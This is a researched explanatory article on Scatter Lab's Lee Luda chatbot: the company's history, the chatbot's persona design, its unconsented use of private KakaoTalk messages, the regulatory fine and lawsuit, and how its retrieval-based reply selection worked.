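# Lee Luda: how Scatter Lab designed and launched its chatbot in December 2020

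## What was Lee Luda, and why was it given the character of a 20-year-old student?

Lee Luda was a Korean-language chatbot that Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, opened to the public on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Its character was a 20-year-old female university student, and it made friendly small talk rather than helping with tasks. More than 750,000 people chatted with it before Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021, amid complaints about its offensive remarks and the company's use of private messages to build it. English-language sources also spell the name Iruda or Lee Lu-da.

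### Scatter Lab before Luda

Kim Jong-yoon founded Scatter Lab in 2011 and was its chief executive when Luda appeared. He now heads the company jointly with Park Se-woong, according to Edaily's *스캐터랩, 대표 직속 안전 전담팀 신설…제타 이용자 보호 체계 강화* (2026). Its business has since moved to Zeta, a service for interactive stories with AI characters.

Scatter Lab spent most of its first decade analysing other people's conversations rather than producing its own. Students from Singapore contacted Kim in early 2015, and their notes, SMU Wiki's *1415T2g1 South Korea/Project Teams/Team 5/Companies/TextAt* (2015), describe a company trying to make sense of the data in messaging apps. Its product at the time, Text At, analysed users' relationships based on the KakaoTalk chats they uploaded. KakaoTalk, which belongs to a separate company, Kakao, is South Korea's dominant messaging app. More than 90 per cent of the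 population uses it, as Oh reports in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (2025). It was the obvious source for anyone who wanted to study how Koreans text each other.

Another early app, Ginger, came out of a partnership with Between, a messenger for couples. Ginger analysed the subjects and habits of a couple's chat and could also produce emotional replies, so the company had the idea of software that answers back some years before Luda. In August 2015, SoftBank Ventures and KTB each invested 650 million won in the company, according to beSUCCESS's *Scatter Lab attracts a 1.3B won investment from Softbank Ventures and KTB* (2015).

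The popular success was Science of Love, which followed in 2016. Users who wondered whether someone liked them downloaded their KakaoTalk conversations with that person, submitted them to the app and paid about $4.50 for an analysis. The app used statistical cues: how long each person took to reply, how often each texted first, and which phrases and emoticons they used. It then produced a report on whether the other person had romantic feelings. The other person wasn't involved and had no way of knowing about the analysis.

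Sources disagree on how many times the app was downloaded. The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) gives more than 2.7 million downloads for South Korea and Japan together. Verdict, citing the technology site The Register, gives a total of 7.5 million by 2020, with no breakdown by country. Growth does not explain the gap, since the smaller figure was published in 2021 and the larger one refers to 2020. Perhaps only one count includes repeat installations, but neither outlet explained its method.

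By the time Luda launched, Scatter Lab had raised about 6.4 billion won (about $5.9 million) from investors including SoftBank's venture arm and the games company NCSoft. On its recruitment page, the company has since listed a total of $34 million raised, with the telecoms company SK Telecom and the games company Krafton also among its investors.

Pingpong, Scatter Lab's chatbot team, made Luda. On *Pingpong AI Research*, its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, the team gives its field as "open-domain" dialogue, or conversation with no fixed subject. Its stated ambition, quoted in The Diplomat, was to build "the first AI in the history of humanity to connect with a human".

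A retrieval-based chatbot answers with a sentence selected from a stored collection, while a generative chatbot, such as ChatGPT, composes its reply word by word. In *이루다 Overview*, a set of slides from Hanyang University, Yoon (2023) classifies the 2020 Luda as retrieval-based and its successor, Luda 2.0, as generative. Scatter Lab could decide who Luda was supposed to be, but because the 2020 version was retrieval-based, her replies had to be sentences that real people had already typed.

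### The launch on Messenger

Before the public launch, the company ran a pilot of about six months with some 2,000 people. Kim told Chea (*Lee Lu-da 2.0*, 2021) that the team went through the pilot conversations, picked out biased and violent words and barred Luda from using them. He later conceded that this had not been enough. Luda launched on 23 December, according to Chea's article and Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021), though The Diplomat and Asia Economy's *'Iruda' and Artificial Intelligence Ethics* give the date as 22 December.

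A new user met Luda in an ordinary Messenger chat that opened with the greeting "Hello, this is your first AI friend Lee Lu-da." Oh describes the accompanying portrait as a slender young woman with big eyes and flawless skin, wearing a crop top and baggy jeans. The character also had an Instagram page.

Scatter Lab launched Luda on Facebook Messenger, a slightly odd choice for a chatbot made from KakaoTalk messages in a country where nearly everybody has KakaoTalk. The reason for the choice is less clear than its effect. Chats with Luda appeared in the same list as chats with real friends, and her messages came in the same short bursts of text, with no voice or moving face to make her less convincing. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) describes the intended experience as close to texting a real person. Scatter Lab launched Luda 2.0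 on its own platform in late 2022, as Lee Seungjin reported in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*.

Scatter Lab encouraged people to build a relationship with Luda through regular talk about nothing in particular, whereas most chatbots Koreans had used until then carried out a command or answered a question, and the conversation ended there. In *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, Lee Hyo-jin attributed Luda's appeal to this casual, playful chat. The timing probably helped. Asia Economy notes that the company marketed Luda actively and that it caught on with people in their teens and twenties who were spending much of the pandemic alone and online.

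Kim later described this aim in grander terms. He told Chea that some people have nobody who accepts and encourages them as they are, and that no government policy can repair this "inequality of relationships", but an AI friend might. He cited letters from users, including one who wrote that Luda had wished them a happy birthday when their own parents had not. Kim said this in August 2021, while defending his decision to bring back a chatbot that had disgraced the company, and he naturally chose grateful letters. But the greeting's phrase "first AI friend" dates from before the controversy, which shows that friendship was the product from the start.

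### The character

Scatter Lab gave Lee Luda a detailed biography because a chatbot meant to be a friend, unlike an assistant that sets alarms, needs something to chat about. Its character was a 20-year-old female university student who was 163 centimetres tall and had a birthday in June. Luda liked the girl group BLACKPINK and enjoyed recording small moments of daily life in photographs and writing. The full name is a pun. The surname Lee is pronounced "ee" in Korean, so Lee Luda sounds the same as *iruda*, a verb meaning to achieve or realise something.

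Luda's texting style did at least as much as these details to make the character convincing. Luda used the acronyms and internet slang of young Koreans, sometimes to the point of seeming "too real", in Yonhap's phrase. AFP's *S. Korean online chatbot suspended for hate speech* attributes its instant popularity to its spontaneous and natural reactions. Scatter Lab already held an enormous stock of messages by people of about that age, so it did not need to write dialogue in a student's voice. According to the company's ethics guideline, which Oh translates and analyses, the team filtered out conversations that clearly clashed with a female student's life, such as those about military service (compulsory for men in South Korea) or professional work.

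Although Scatter Lab had designed Luda as a 20-year-old, in January 2021, under attack for the chatbot's remarks about minorities, it asked the public to think of Luda as "a kid just learning to have a conversation". Oh objects that the metaphor spreads responsibility from the developers to everyone who talks to the chatbot. The metaphor also didn't fit the character users had met, a young adult with an adult's fluency.

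### The reasons for its age and sex

On 8 January 2021, when users were already circulating sexual conversations with Luda, Kim answered questions from the public on the development team's blog. One question was why the company had made Luda a 20-year-old female student. Kim replied that Scatter Lab was considering both male and female chatbots and that the female one "simply came out first" because of the development schedule.

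This explanation is thin. It accounts for the absence of a male Luda, but not for why the company started with a female one, and it doesn't address her age. By November 2023 Scatter Lab was offering a male character, Kang Da-on, a 25-year-old art student whom Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* presents as a warm counterpart to the lively Luda. That lends Kim's answer some support, but it is weak evidence of what the company planned in 2020, because it comes nearly three years later and after a long public argument about Luda's sex.

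Choi Yaeji, the company's head of product, was more forthcoming in a broadcast interview that Oh quotes. She said the team had at first considered both sexes, but most of its members were women and thought they would do better with a female character. Teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties were also the main target audience. Her account and Kim's can both be true, though she described the choice as deliberate and he described it as an accident of timing.

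Choi said the team had made Luda for girls and women, which partly explains the character's age, since a 20-year-old could pass as a friend to both a schoolgirl and a woman of thirty. The company's user figures fit the younger end of that audience. About 85 per cent of users were teenagers and 12 per cent were in their twenties, as Shim reported in *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics* (2021). The figures do not divide users by sex, so they cannot confirm that Luda reached girls and women. The team may also have chosen the age because the sentences Luda could say came from women in their twenties.

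Critics doubted that the choice was innocent. Lee Jae-woong, who founded the web portal Daum and later ran the car-sharing company Socar, wrote on Facebook that a woman of that age easily becomes a target of sexual harassment in South Korean society. He argued that developers who had kept this in mind would have picked a different age and sex. Oh goes further and calls Luda a stereotype of young womanhood that fits male fantasies. She compares Luda to voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, whose default female voices repeat the old stereotype of the helpful woman assistant. The comparison is not exact, because Luda was meant to be a friend rather than an assistant. But Oh also argues that companies make a character a woman when they want it to seem warm and approachable, and so treat closeness as women's work.

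In his August 2021 interview, Kim rejected the bluntest form of the accusation, that misogynist male developers in their thirties had dreamed up an obedient, cute 20-year-old. He said Luda's developers, including Choi, were women in their twenties and thirties who cared about women's rights, and he could not accept that they had created it for sexual harassment.

If that is accurate, it refutes the charge about motive. It matches what Choi had said about the team, and there is no evidence that anyone at Scatter Lab intended Luda to be a sexual plaything. But Oh points out that the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the company's software developers and engineers were men. Both descriptions can be true if Kim meant the people who shaped the character and Oh meant the whole company. Neither gives a headcount, so it is hard to know how much say the women had over the product or the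 decision to release it.

Lee Jae-woong's objection was about what would foreseeably happen to a character of that age and sex once the public could use it, so a reply about who the developers were does not answer it. Kim had already written in the January blog post that experience with the company's earlier services had made it obvious that people would treat the chatbot in socially unacceptable ways. He added that it made no great difference whether the AI was male or female. That may be true, but Scatter Lab had no male version of Luda for comparison, and the guides to making the chatbot a "sex slave", which appeared on male-dominated forums within about a week of the launch, were about a young woman.

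The sex of the developers also doesn't settle whether Luda was too obliging. Women had written its sentences, but mostly in chats with boyfriends or men they hoped to date. Oh suspects that Luda responded to sexual advances as it did because it had learned how young heterosexual women behave towards a romantic interest. This is reasonable but remains conjecture because, as Oh concedes, Scatter Lab has not disclosed what those conversations contained.

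## Where did the ten billion messages come from?

The messages came from private KakaoTalk chats that users had uploaded to Text At and Science of Love, Scatter Lab's two relationship apps, for an analysis of their relationships. Scatter Lab kept the chats and later built a chatbot from them. Critics called this theft, although nobody had broken into KakaoTalk and Kakao had not supplied the chats.

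### From a couple's chat to Luda

Suppose a 24-year-old woman texts her boyfriend that she got home safely. A few months later, he wonders how she feels about him, so he exports their chat history from KakaoTalk and uploads it to Science of Love. He gets his report, and Scatter Lab keeps the whole chat, including her message.

The company could then add the message to the training data, from which its model learned which reply suits which conversation. Because a woman in her twenties had written the message, the company could perhaps also add it to the response database, which stored the sentences Luda could say. A stranger on Facebook might then receive her message to her boyfriend word for word. It is unclear whether the response database contained only sentences from women who had used the apps themselves, or also sentences from women whose partners had.

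The woman in this example had uploaded nothing and may never have heard of Science of Love. The later argument over consent was about what users agreed to when they logged in, so it concerned only him. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists the violations that South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), found in April 2021. None of them deals specifically with people in her position.

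### The size of the collection

In January 2021, Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that Scatter Lab had collected about ten billion messages and selected 100 million of them for Luda. Scatter Lab's ten-billion figure predates the chatbot. Kim (2019) advertised a smart conversational AI made with ten billion pieces of KakaoTalk data in *100억건의 카카오톡 데이터로 똑똑한 일상대화 인공지능 만들기*, a talk at the programmers' conference PyCon Korea.

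The PIPC found that Scatter Lab had trained its model on slightly fewer messages, around 9.4 billion from about 600,000 users, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an English summary of the decision. The company may have rounded up, or ten billion may have been everything the apps had gathered and 9.4 billion the part used for training. The 2019 talk slightly favours the second explanation because the apps kept collecting chats after it, though people often use round numbers in the titles of talks.

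One newspaper's figure of 100 billion is almost certainly a translation error. Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million, called *eok*, so ten billion is "100 eok", which is easy to mistranslate as "100 billion".

English-language reports also disagree about what the billions refer to. Some call them "conversations", but the PIPC counted single lines of chat. Its figures average about 15,700 lines per user, which is plausible for texts but not for conversations. A couple exchanging fifty messages a day would reach that total in about ten months. Since those lines include the other person's side of the chat, Scatter Lab probably held messages from many more than 600,000 people.

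Luda could repeat only the 100 million messages in its response database, which was about 1 per cent of the size of the training data. News reports often merge the two, which gives the impression that it could repeat any of the ten billion. Scatter Lab used the rest to train the model to pick fitting replies, so the people who wrote them ran much less risk of a stranger reading their words in a chat with Luda.

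### Consent by logging in

Scatter Lab based its case for using the messages on the two apps' privacy policies, which listed "new service development" as one purpose for collecting personal information. Users did not have to agree to this purpose separately. Science of Love displayed the sentence "By logging in, you agree to the privacy policy", and the company treated the login as consent.

Four civic groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, criticized this arrangement on 13 January 2021, two days after Scatter Lab suspended Luda. Choi reported in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation* that the groups argued the Personal Information Protection Act requires a company to get separate consent for each item.

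The PIPC also rejected the company's case, for reasons summarised in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021). It found that users could not have foreseen from the words "new service development" that Scatter Lab would use their messages to build and run Luda. The company had restricted their control over their own information and exposed them to harm they could not predict. The PIPC also found it hard to believe that users had agreed to a new service that could reveal their conversations to other people. It concluded that Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it had collected them.

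Luda could reveal users' conversations because it was a retrieval-based chatbot, which normally works by showing stored messages to strangers. If Scatter Lab had used the chats only to study how Koreans text, a user's messages might never have reached anyone outside the company. Users who had paid to find out whether somebody liked them could hardly have guessed from three words in a privacy policy that strangers would see their messages.

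Park, a partner at a Seoul law firm, has some sympathy for companies in this position. When they collect data, they often do not know what they will later build with it, and going back to ask for fresh consent is difficult. So they describe the purpose vaguely, which may make the consent invalid. The difficulty of asking again is a weaker excuse for Scatter Lab than for a company that has lost touch with the people in its data, because Scatter Lab still ran both apps and could have asked users plainly about chatbots the next time they logged in.

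The company could not have asked everyone that way. Jo reports that it had failed to destroy the personal information of people who had closed their accounts, and had neither destroyed nor separately stored the information of people who had been inactive for more than a year. The PIPC also found that the apps, which invited people to upload their chats with lovers, had processed information about users' sex lives without the separate consent that the law requires. A general agreement at login was even less adequate for such information.

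In a later civil suit, Scatter Lab also argued that training the model was scientific research. IAPP's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* explains that South Korean law allows companies to use pseudonymised data without consent for purposes that include scientific research. Pseudonymising data means removing or replacing the details that identify a person. The Act defines scientific research broadly. Its English text, available from the USTR, the US government's trade office, includes technological development and privately funded research, so a startup training a language model might well qualify. But the exemption applied only if Scatter Lab had pseudonymised the messages first.

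### Names, phone numbers and addresses

Scatter Lab said it had removed letters and numbers from the messages to protect the people in them. The PIPC found that the company had taken no steps to delete or encrypt names, mobile phone numbers and addresses before training its model on the 9.4 billion messages.

These statements are probably about different data, in which case they do not conflict. The PIPC's finding concerns the training data. If the company did filter out letters and numbers, it must have done so in the response database. It would have been natural to start there, since users would see only sentences from that database.

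The filter did not work well enough even for the response database. Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the reuse of the dating app's data came to light after Luda began giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers. Kang likewise mentions phone numbers and addresses in people's chats with Luda. Neither reporter gives a count, so it is unclear how often this happened. But Luda could only repeat sentences from the response database, so any real address in a reply must have been in it, regardless of what Scatter Lab had left in the training data.

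The method may explain the failure. If "letters" meant the Latin alphabet, the filter would catch an email address but not a Korean name or street written in Korean script. Deleting digits would not remove a phone number spelled out in words. Park argues in the industry's defence that finding and removing every personal detail from free-form text is very hard in practice, and suggests that the law should not punish a company that misses some without intent or gross negligence. Such a rule might have helped Scatter Lab with the response database, but it would not have excused the training data, because the PIPC found that the company had not tried to remove personal details from it.

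### The GitHub release

Scatter Lab also shared 1,431 of the KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, together with AI models, from October 2019 to January 2021. The PIPC found 22 first names and 34 place names in the messages, along with people's sex and whether the person they were texting was a friend or a lover.

Sources differ on how precise the place names were. Future of Privacy Forum says they excluded districts and neighbourhoods, while Jo and Park both say they included them. Park, writing in Korean for a law journal, is the safer source. The difference matters because a first name reveals little in a city of millions, but an acquaintance might recognise someone from a first name combined with a neighbourhood and details of a love affair.

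The law forbids anyone who gives pseudonymised data to a third party from including information that could identify a particular person. The PIPC ruled that Scatter Lab had broken this rule by making the messages available to anyone. Park first summarises the offence as sharing messages from the response database without pseudonymising them. But the GitHub release is the only sharing Park goes on to describe, so this is probably the same finding in looser words.

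The GitHub release was tiny compared with the 9.4 billion messages in the training data, but it stayed online for about fifteen months. It also helps date the company's change of course. According to the PIPC, Scatter Lab used the apps' messages for Luda between February 2020 and January 2021. The GitHub release and the PyCon talk both came earlier, so the company was already working on conversational AI with KakaoTalk data before that period.

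### The penalty

The PIPC opened its investigation into personal data on 12 January 2021, and the Korea Internet & Security Agency was also investigating. Chae (2021) noted in *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages* that there had been no reports of an investigation into Luda's offensive remarks.

Scatter Lab set no minimum age for its services and collected the personal information of children under 14 without their parents' consent. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) gives the PIPC's figures as 48,000 children through Text At, 120,000 through Science of Love and 39,000 through Luda, or 207,000 in all. The total may count some children more than once. The 39,000 who chatted with Luda were about 5 per cent of its users and were not a source of the messages used to build it.

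On 28 April 2021 the PIPC announced that it had found eight violations and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900), made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine. It also issued corrective orders. The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed about the case. He said it made clear that a company may not indiscriminately use information collected for one service in others without informing people and obtaining their explicit consent. Scatter Lab said it would carry out the corrective orders and felt "a heavy sense of social responsibility".

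The sum came to about 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users, and to less than 2 per cent of the money Scatter Lab had raised from investors by the time Luda launched. The decision mattered more as a precedent, because the PIPC had never before punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* contrasts the case with a tougher decision in January 2025 about Kakao Pay, a payments company that had passed the data of 40 million users to the Chinese firm Alipay. The PIPC imposed fines of 8.3 billion won and ordered Alipay to erase the algorithm it had built with the data. Scatter Lab had planned from the start to destroy Luda's model and response database once the investigation was over.

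Parke (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Intimacies*, calls the case an example of "data extractivism", in which companies treat people's personal lives as raw material, and connects it with the way Luda encouraged users to feel close to a young female character. The argument fits Luda's history, since Scatter Lab used messages that people had written to those they loved to make software that imitated affection toward strangers. Clearer consent would have met the PIPC's main objection but would not have resolved Parke's concern about companies that profit from simulated intimacy. Parke wants rules that also address transparency and abusive users, and finds that Canada's proposed laws on AI and online harms lacked clear definitions and protections for such systems.

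### The users' lawsuit

Kang reported that by the evening of 21 January 2021, 286 people whose chats Scatter Lab had used had applied to join a collective lawsuit through a website for joint claims, without waiting for the regulator. They first wanted to secure the evidence, so they asked that both the original store of ten billion messages and the response database be preserved. They feared that they could not prove any harm once the company had destroyed its data.

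The case took more than four years. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs, finding that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court also rejected the arguments that the company had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that the training counted as scientific research.

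The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). Scatter Lab could manage that for a few hundred plaintiffs, but paying even the lowest award to all 600,000 users would cost 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the PIPC's penalty. The company had appealed by mid-July 2025, and no ruling appears to have been published.

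## How did Lee Luda choose what to say?

The PIPC's investigation found that Luda answered each message by searching about 100 million stored sentences for ones that suited the conversation, then sending the best of them. Scatter Lab's blog similarly described an algorithm that "finds the best responses depending on the context", according to *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*.

Most of the finer detail comes from Yoon, who surveyed the company's technology from outside. Yoon says Scatter Lab based an early version, "Luda α", on XiaoIce, a social chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014. A later version, "Luda β", retrieved a set of candidate replies and then ranked them. Yoon doesn't explain what Scatter Lab took from XiaoIce or say whether β was the version released to the public. β was probably that version or close to it, because Yoon dates β's language model to 2020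 and Luda launched in the last days of that year.

### BERT and Dialogue-BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that software can compare. During training, the model predicts hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. The original BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence followed another. Developers can then fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of a particular task. BERT is a tool for comparing texts rather than writing them, so it suited a retrieval-based chatbot.

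The Korea Herald reported in January 2021 that Luda was believed to use "mesh autoencoders", a Google technology. Yoon doesn't mention them. The phrase may be a garbled description of BERT, since hiding words in training is usually called "masking".

Google trained BERT on books and Wikipedia, but Scatter Lab trained Dialogue-BERT only on chat. Yoon shows why with two samples of Korean. One is an encyclopedia entry on the sixteenth-century admiral Yi Sun-sin, written in full sentences with dates and titles. In the other, two friends on KakaoTalk agree to go out for tteokbokki (spicy rice cakes). They leave out spaces, misspell words for fun and use single consonants as shorthand for "yes" and "let's go". A model trained on text like the encyclopedia entry would have had few examples of this kind of writing.

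Chat also has a different structure. Park, Lee and Kim (2022) point out in *DBERT* that sentences in an encyclopedia usually follow closely from one another, while in a chat the speaker keeps changing and neighbouring lines may be only loosely connected. They trained their own model, unrelated to Scatter Lab's despite the name, on chat and had it search about 100,000 conversations for the matching one. It ranked the right conversation first in 56.8 per cent of searches, compared with 41.6 per cent for their earlier sentence model. The test somewhat favoured the new model because the researchers had used the same automatic method to build its training examples and the test's correct answers.

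Whang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *An Effective Domain Adaptive Post-Training Method for BERT in Response Selection*, found that BERT had limitations on specialised text and proposed further training on text from the same field. Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Poly-encoders*, found that their model chose replies better after training on discussions from Reddit than after training on books and Wikipedia. Scatter Lab's engineers summarised this result in a set of slides in February 2020.

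Dialogue-BERT grew considerably in the year before Luda's launch, by Yoon's figures:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 32 GB | 400 GB |
| Parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) | 100 million | 400 million |
| Length of conversation it could process | 5 turns, up to 48 tokens | 10 turns, up to 128 tokens |
| Training tasks | Hidden words; whether one sentence follows another | Hidden words; the correct order of sentences |

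A token is a word or part of a word, so 128 tokens over ten turns allowed about 13 per turn. That is enough for most text messages, though a few long ones would use up all 128. The new training task was harder than the old one. A model can often identify a sentence from an unrelated conversation by its subject alone, but to put two lines from the same conversation in order, it must detect, at least roughly, how one answers the other.

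### From the conversation to a reply

The 2019 system had three ways of finding a reply. It could look for a stored message that resembled the user's and send the reply paired with it. It could score stored replies directly against the user's message. Or it could sort the message into one of 1,384 types of reaction, such as agreement or thanks, and answer accordingly. Yoon rates the first method best for quality and worst for coverage, and the third best for coverage and worst for quality. The first method's replies are likely to fit because they once followed a nearly identical message, but many messages have no close match.

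Luda β compared the conversation with the response database in two stages. Dialogue-BERT first converted up to ten recent turns into a vector, *c*. Each stored sentence had a vector of its own, *r*, and the system measured how closely the two pointed in the same direction, using cosine similarity:

cos(*c*, *r*) = (*c* · *r*) / (|*c*| × |*r*|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. If *c* were (3, 4) and *r* were (4, 3), the dot product would be 24 and each length 5, so the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. The maximum is 1. In practice, the vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

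This replaced an older search based on TF-IDF, which matches texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. TF-IDF would not connect "I'm starving" with "Let's order chicken" because they share no words, but a model trained on chat can learn that one often follows the other.

Cosine similarity was fast because the company could calculate the vectors for all 100 million sentences in advance. When a message arrived, the system only had to encode the conversation and compare its vector with the stored ones. But it had to compress the whole conversation into one vector before considering any particular reply, so details could get lost.

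A cross-encoder avoids this loss by processing the conversation and a candidate reply together, so every word in one can affect how the model interprets every word in the other. It is more accurate but, as teaching slides from Jeonbuk National University (2023) explain, it must run again for every candidate. At a hypothetical rate of 10,000 pairs a second, Scatter Lab's servers would need nearly three hours to check the whole response database for a single reply. Baek (2019), one of the company's engineers, had raised this problem in a seminar on *Multi-Turn Response Selection for Chatbots with Deep Attention Matching Network*. He noted that using BERT this way took a lot of computation and meant the stored replies could not be prepared in advance, and wondered whether that would cause trouble in a live service.

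So the fast search produced a shortlist, and a slower model ranked it. Yoon does not give the length of the shortlist but identifies the second model as an improved poly-encoder, the compromise that Humeau and colleagues had proposed. Scatter Lab's *Poly-encoders* (2020) sets out the method. The reply still has one vector, *r*, which the company can calculate in advance, but the conversation has several summaries, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ, each giving weight to different parts of it. The model combines them afresh for each candidate:

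*z*(*r*) = *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ, where (*w*₁, …, *w*ₘ) = softmax(*r* · *z*₁, …, *r* · *z*ₘ)

score = *r* · *z*(*r*)

Softmax turns any set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. If a candidate mentions noodles, the summary that best reflects the talk about food gets the most weight. The extra step makes the model slower than a plain cosine search, though still much faster than a cross-encoder. It also leaves no single conversation vector for searching the entire database.

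A poly-encoder learns from real conversations. The standard method mixes the message that came next in a conversation with messages from other conversations, and trains the model to score the correct one highest. Nobody has to label the data, which is why billions of private chats were so useful to Scatter Lab. But the model learns what people tend to say next, whether or not it is true or kind.

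Scatter Lab then fine-tuned the ranking with human judgements based on the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, a measure that Google had introduced in early 2020 with its chatbot Meena. People rate whether a reply makes sense in context and whether it is specific to the conversation. Google used the average of the two ratings to evaluate chatbots, while Scatter Lab used such ratings to train one. They would have helped to correct a common fault of reply-selection models, which tend to favour bland replies, such as "That's nice", that would fit almost any conversation.

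### A worked example

Suppose a user mentions having black-bean noodles for lunch and asks a few turns later, "What shall we eat tonight?" Yoon uses a similar question to explain the 2019 model. The candidate replies below are partly Yoon's, but all the scores are invented.

| Candidate reply | Cosine similarity | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| "How about black-bean noodles?" | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| "Let's get tteokbokki!" | 0.88 | 0.82 |
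| "Hmm, not sure…" | 0.84 | 0.51 |

All three replies get through the first stage, since each could easily follow a question about dinner. The noodle reply ranks first because it is a common answer. In the second stage, the poly-encoder gives more weight to the earlier mention of lunch, so the noodle reply drops to last. "Hmm, not sure…" makes sense but would also suit many other questions. The tteokbokki reply is both sensible and specific, so Luda sends it, exactly as a woman once typed it to someone else.

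### How selection made a character

Lee Luda's character as a 20-year-old student came mainly from the response database, which held only messages by women in their twenties. Scatter Lab also removed duplicates, poor-quality messages and sentences that contradicted the character. Any message the ranking selected from the rest was likely to sound like a young woman texting, slang included. The procedure did not require the model to represent a 20-year-old student.

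The same method made it hard for Luda to stay consistent. "I have a cat" and "I'm allergic to cats" both suit a 20-year-old student, so a filter that checks each sentence against the character would keep both, and Luda might send them on different days. Its opinions could also change, since a slightly different question could bring up a sentence by a different woman. Questions about Luda's height or birthday needed one fixed answer. Scatter Lab may have written those answers by hand, though Yoon doesn't mention it.

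The model also couldn't use anything from before the last ten turns, unless Scatter Lab had added a separate memory. Luda didn't need to know the date to wish a happy birthday to the user whose parents had forgotten it. If the user had just mentioned the birthday, a stored "happy birthday" would have ranked high, though the greeting may have meant just as much to the user.

Scatter Lab played down the fact that these were real people's sentences. It told The Korea Times (2021) that the database consisted of "independent, separate sentences" and that its algorithms learned only patterns of dialogue. It also argued that there was no risk of a leak because the AI stored data as vectors, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. That may be a reasonable description of the ranking model, but users can't read vectors, so the system also had to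 keep the original sentences to send to them. Separating a sentence from its conversation also doesn't remove an address it contains. Kim Jong-yoon did not answer when Chea asked whether the old Luda had repeated sentences from the database, and said instead that the company had removed personal information.

Developers often prefer retrieval because they can control what the chatbot is able to say. Yoon lists this control among retrieval's advantages, along with good conversation from a fairly small model, and gives the cost of curating the database as the main drawback. Scatter Lab's database was so large and hard to curate that the company lost much of this control. One person reading a sentence every second for eight hours a day would need almost fourteen working years to read 100 million. The company had to rely largely on automatic filters, which could miss an opinion that contained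 no banned word. If the human ratings covered only sense and specificity, they were no safeguard either, because a specific insult could outrank a vague but harmless reply.

### Did Luda learn from its users?

Luda almost certainly did not learn from its users while it was in service. Many people assumed it had picked up its offensive remarks from them, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016. Kim rejected the comparison on 8 January 2021. According to the Korea Herald, he said that Luda "will not immediately apply" users' conversations to its learning system. He said the company would train it gradually to recognise unacceptable language, and he expected the first results within the first quarter. Scatter Lab suspended Luda within days, before any such training could have affected the public version.

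Kim had an interest in denying that Luda was another Tay, but Luda's design supports his denial. The PIPC traced Luda's sentences to Text At and Science of Love, so a user could not add a sentence to the database by typing it on Messenger. Scatter Lab was still building a system for continual learning from real-world data in 2022, its technology chief, Hwang Seong-gu, told Yozm IT (*황성구 스캐터랩 CTO*, 2022).

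Users could still steer Luda within a single chat, because it chose each reply based on the last ten turns, which included their messages. If someone kept talking about sex or insulting a minority, replies on that subject were more likely to rank high. In a screenshot, this would look much like learning. But the effect ended once those messages were no longer among the last ten turns, and it didn't affect anyone else's conversation.

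### Luda 2.0 and Zeta

In August 2021, Kim told Chea that the next Luda would say only "completely new sentences" that were not in the database. If the data included "I'm still doing this", for example, Luda might say "I'm working hard". By 2022, people could talk to a version of Luda on Nutty, Scatter Lab's own messaging app. Yoon compared Luda 2.0 with a "previous" model that still selected replies but had only 130 million parameters and a range of 15 turns. Those figures do not match the 2020 version, and the model may be the one on Nutty.

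Scatter Lab officially launched Luda 2.0 on Nutty on 27 October 2022. It ran on Luda Gen 1, a generative model with 2.3 billion parameters, almost six times as many as the 2020 Dialogue-BERT. Its design was based on OpenAI's GPT-2, and it generated each reply from up to 30 turns of conversation, along with the time and profile information. Scatter Lab's engineers had already discussed generated replies in a June 2019 seminar, *Not only Retrieval, But also Generation*.

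The change meant that Luda sent strangers' messages word for word much less often, if at all. Lee Seungjin reported that Scatter Lab blocked Luda 2.0 from using sentences written by people and had pseudonymised its training data. Pseudonymising the data still mattered because generative models sometimes reproduce text they have memorised. Scatter Lab could also no longer delete a bad reply from a list, so it had to train the model to avoid it.

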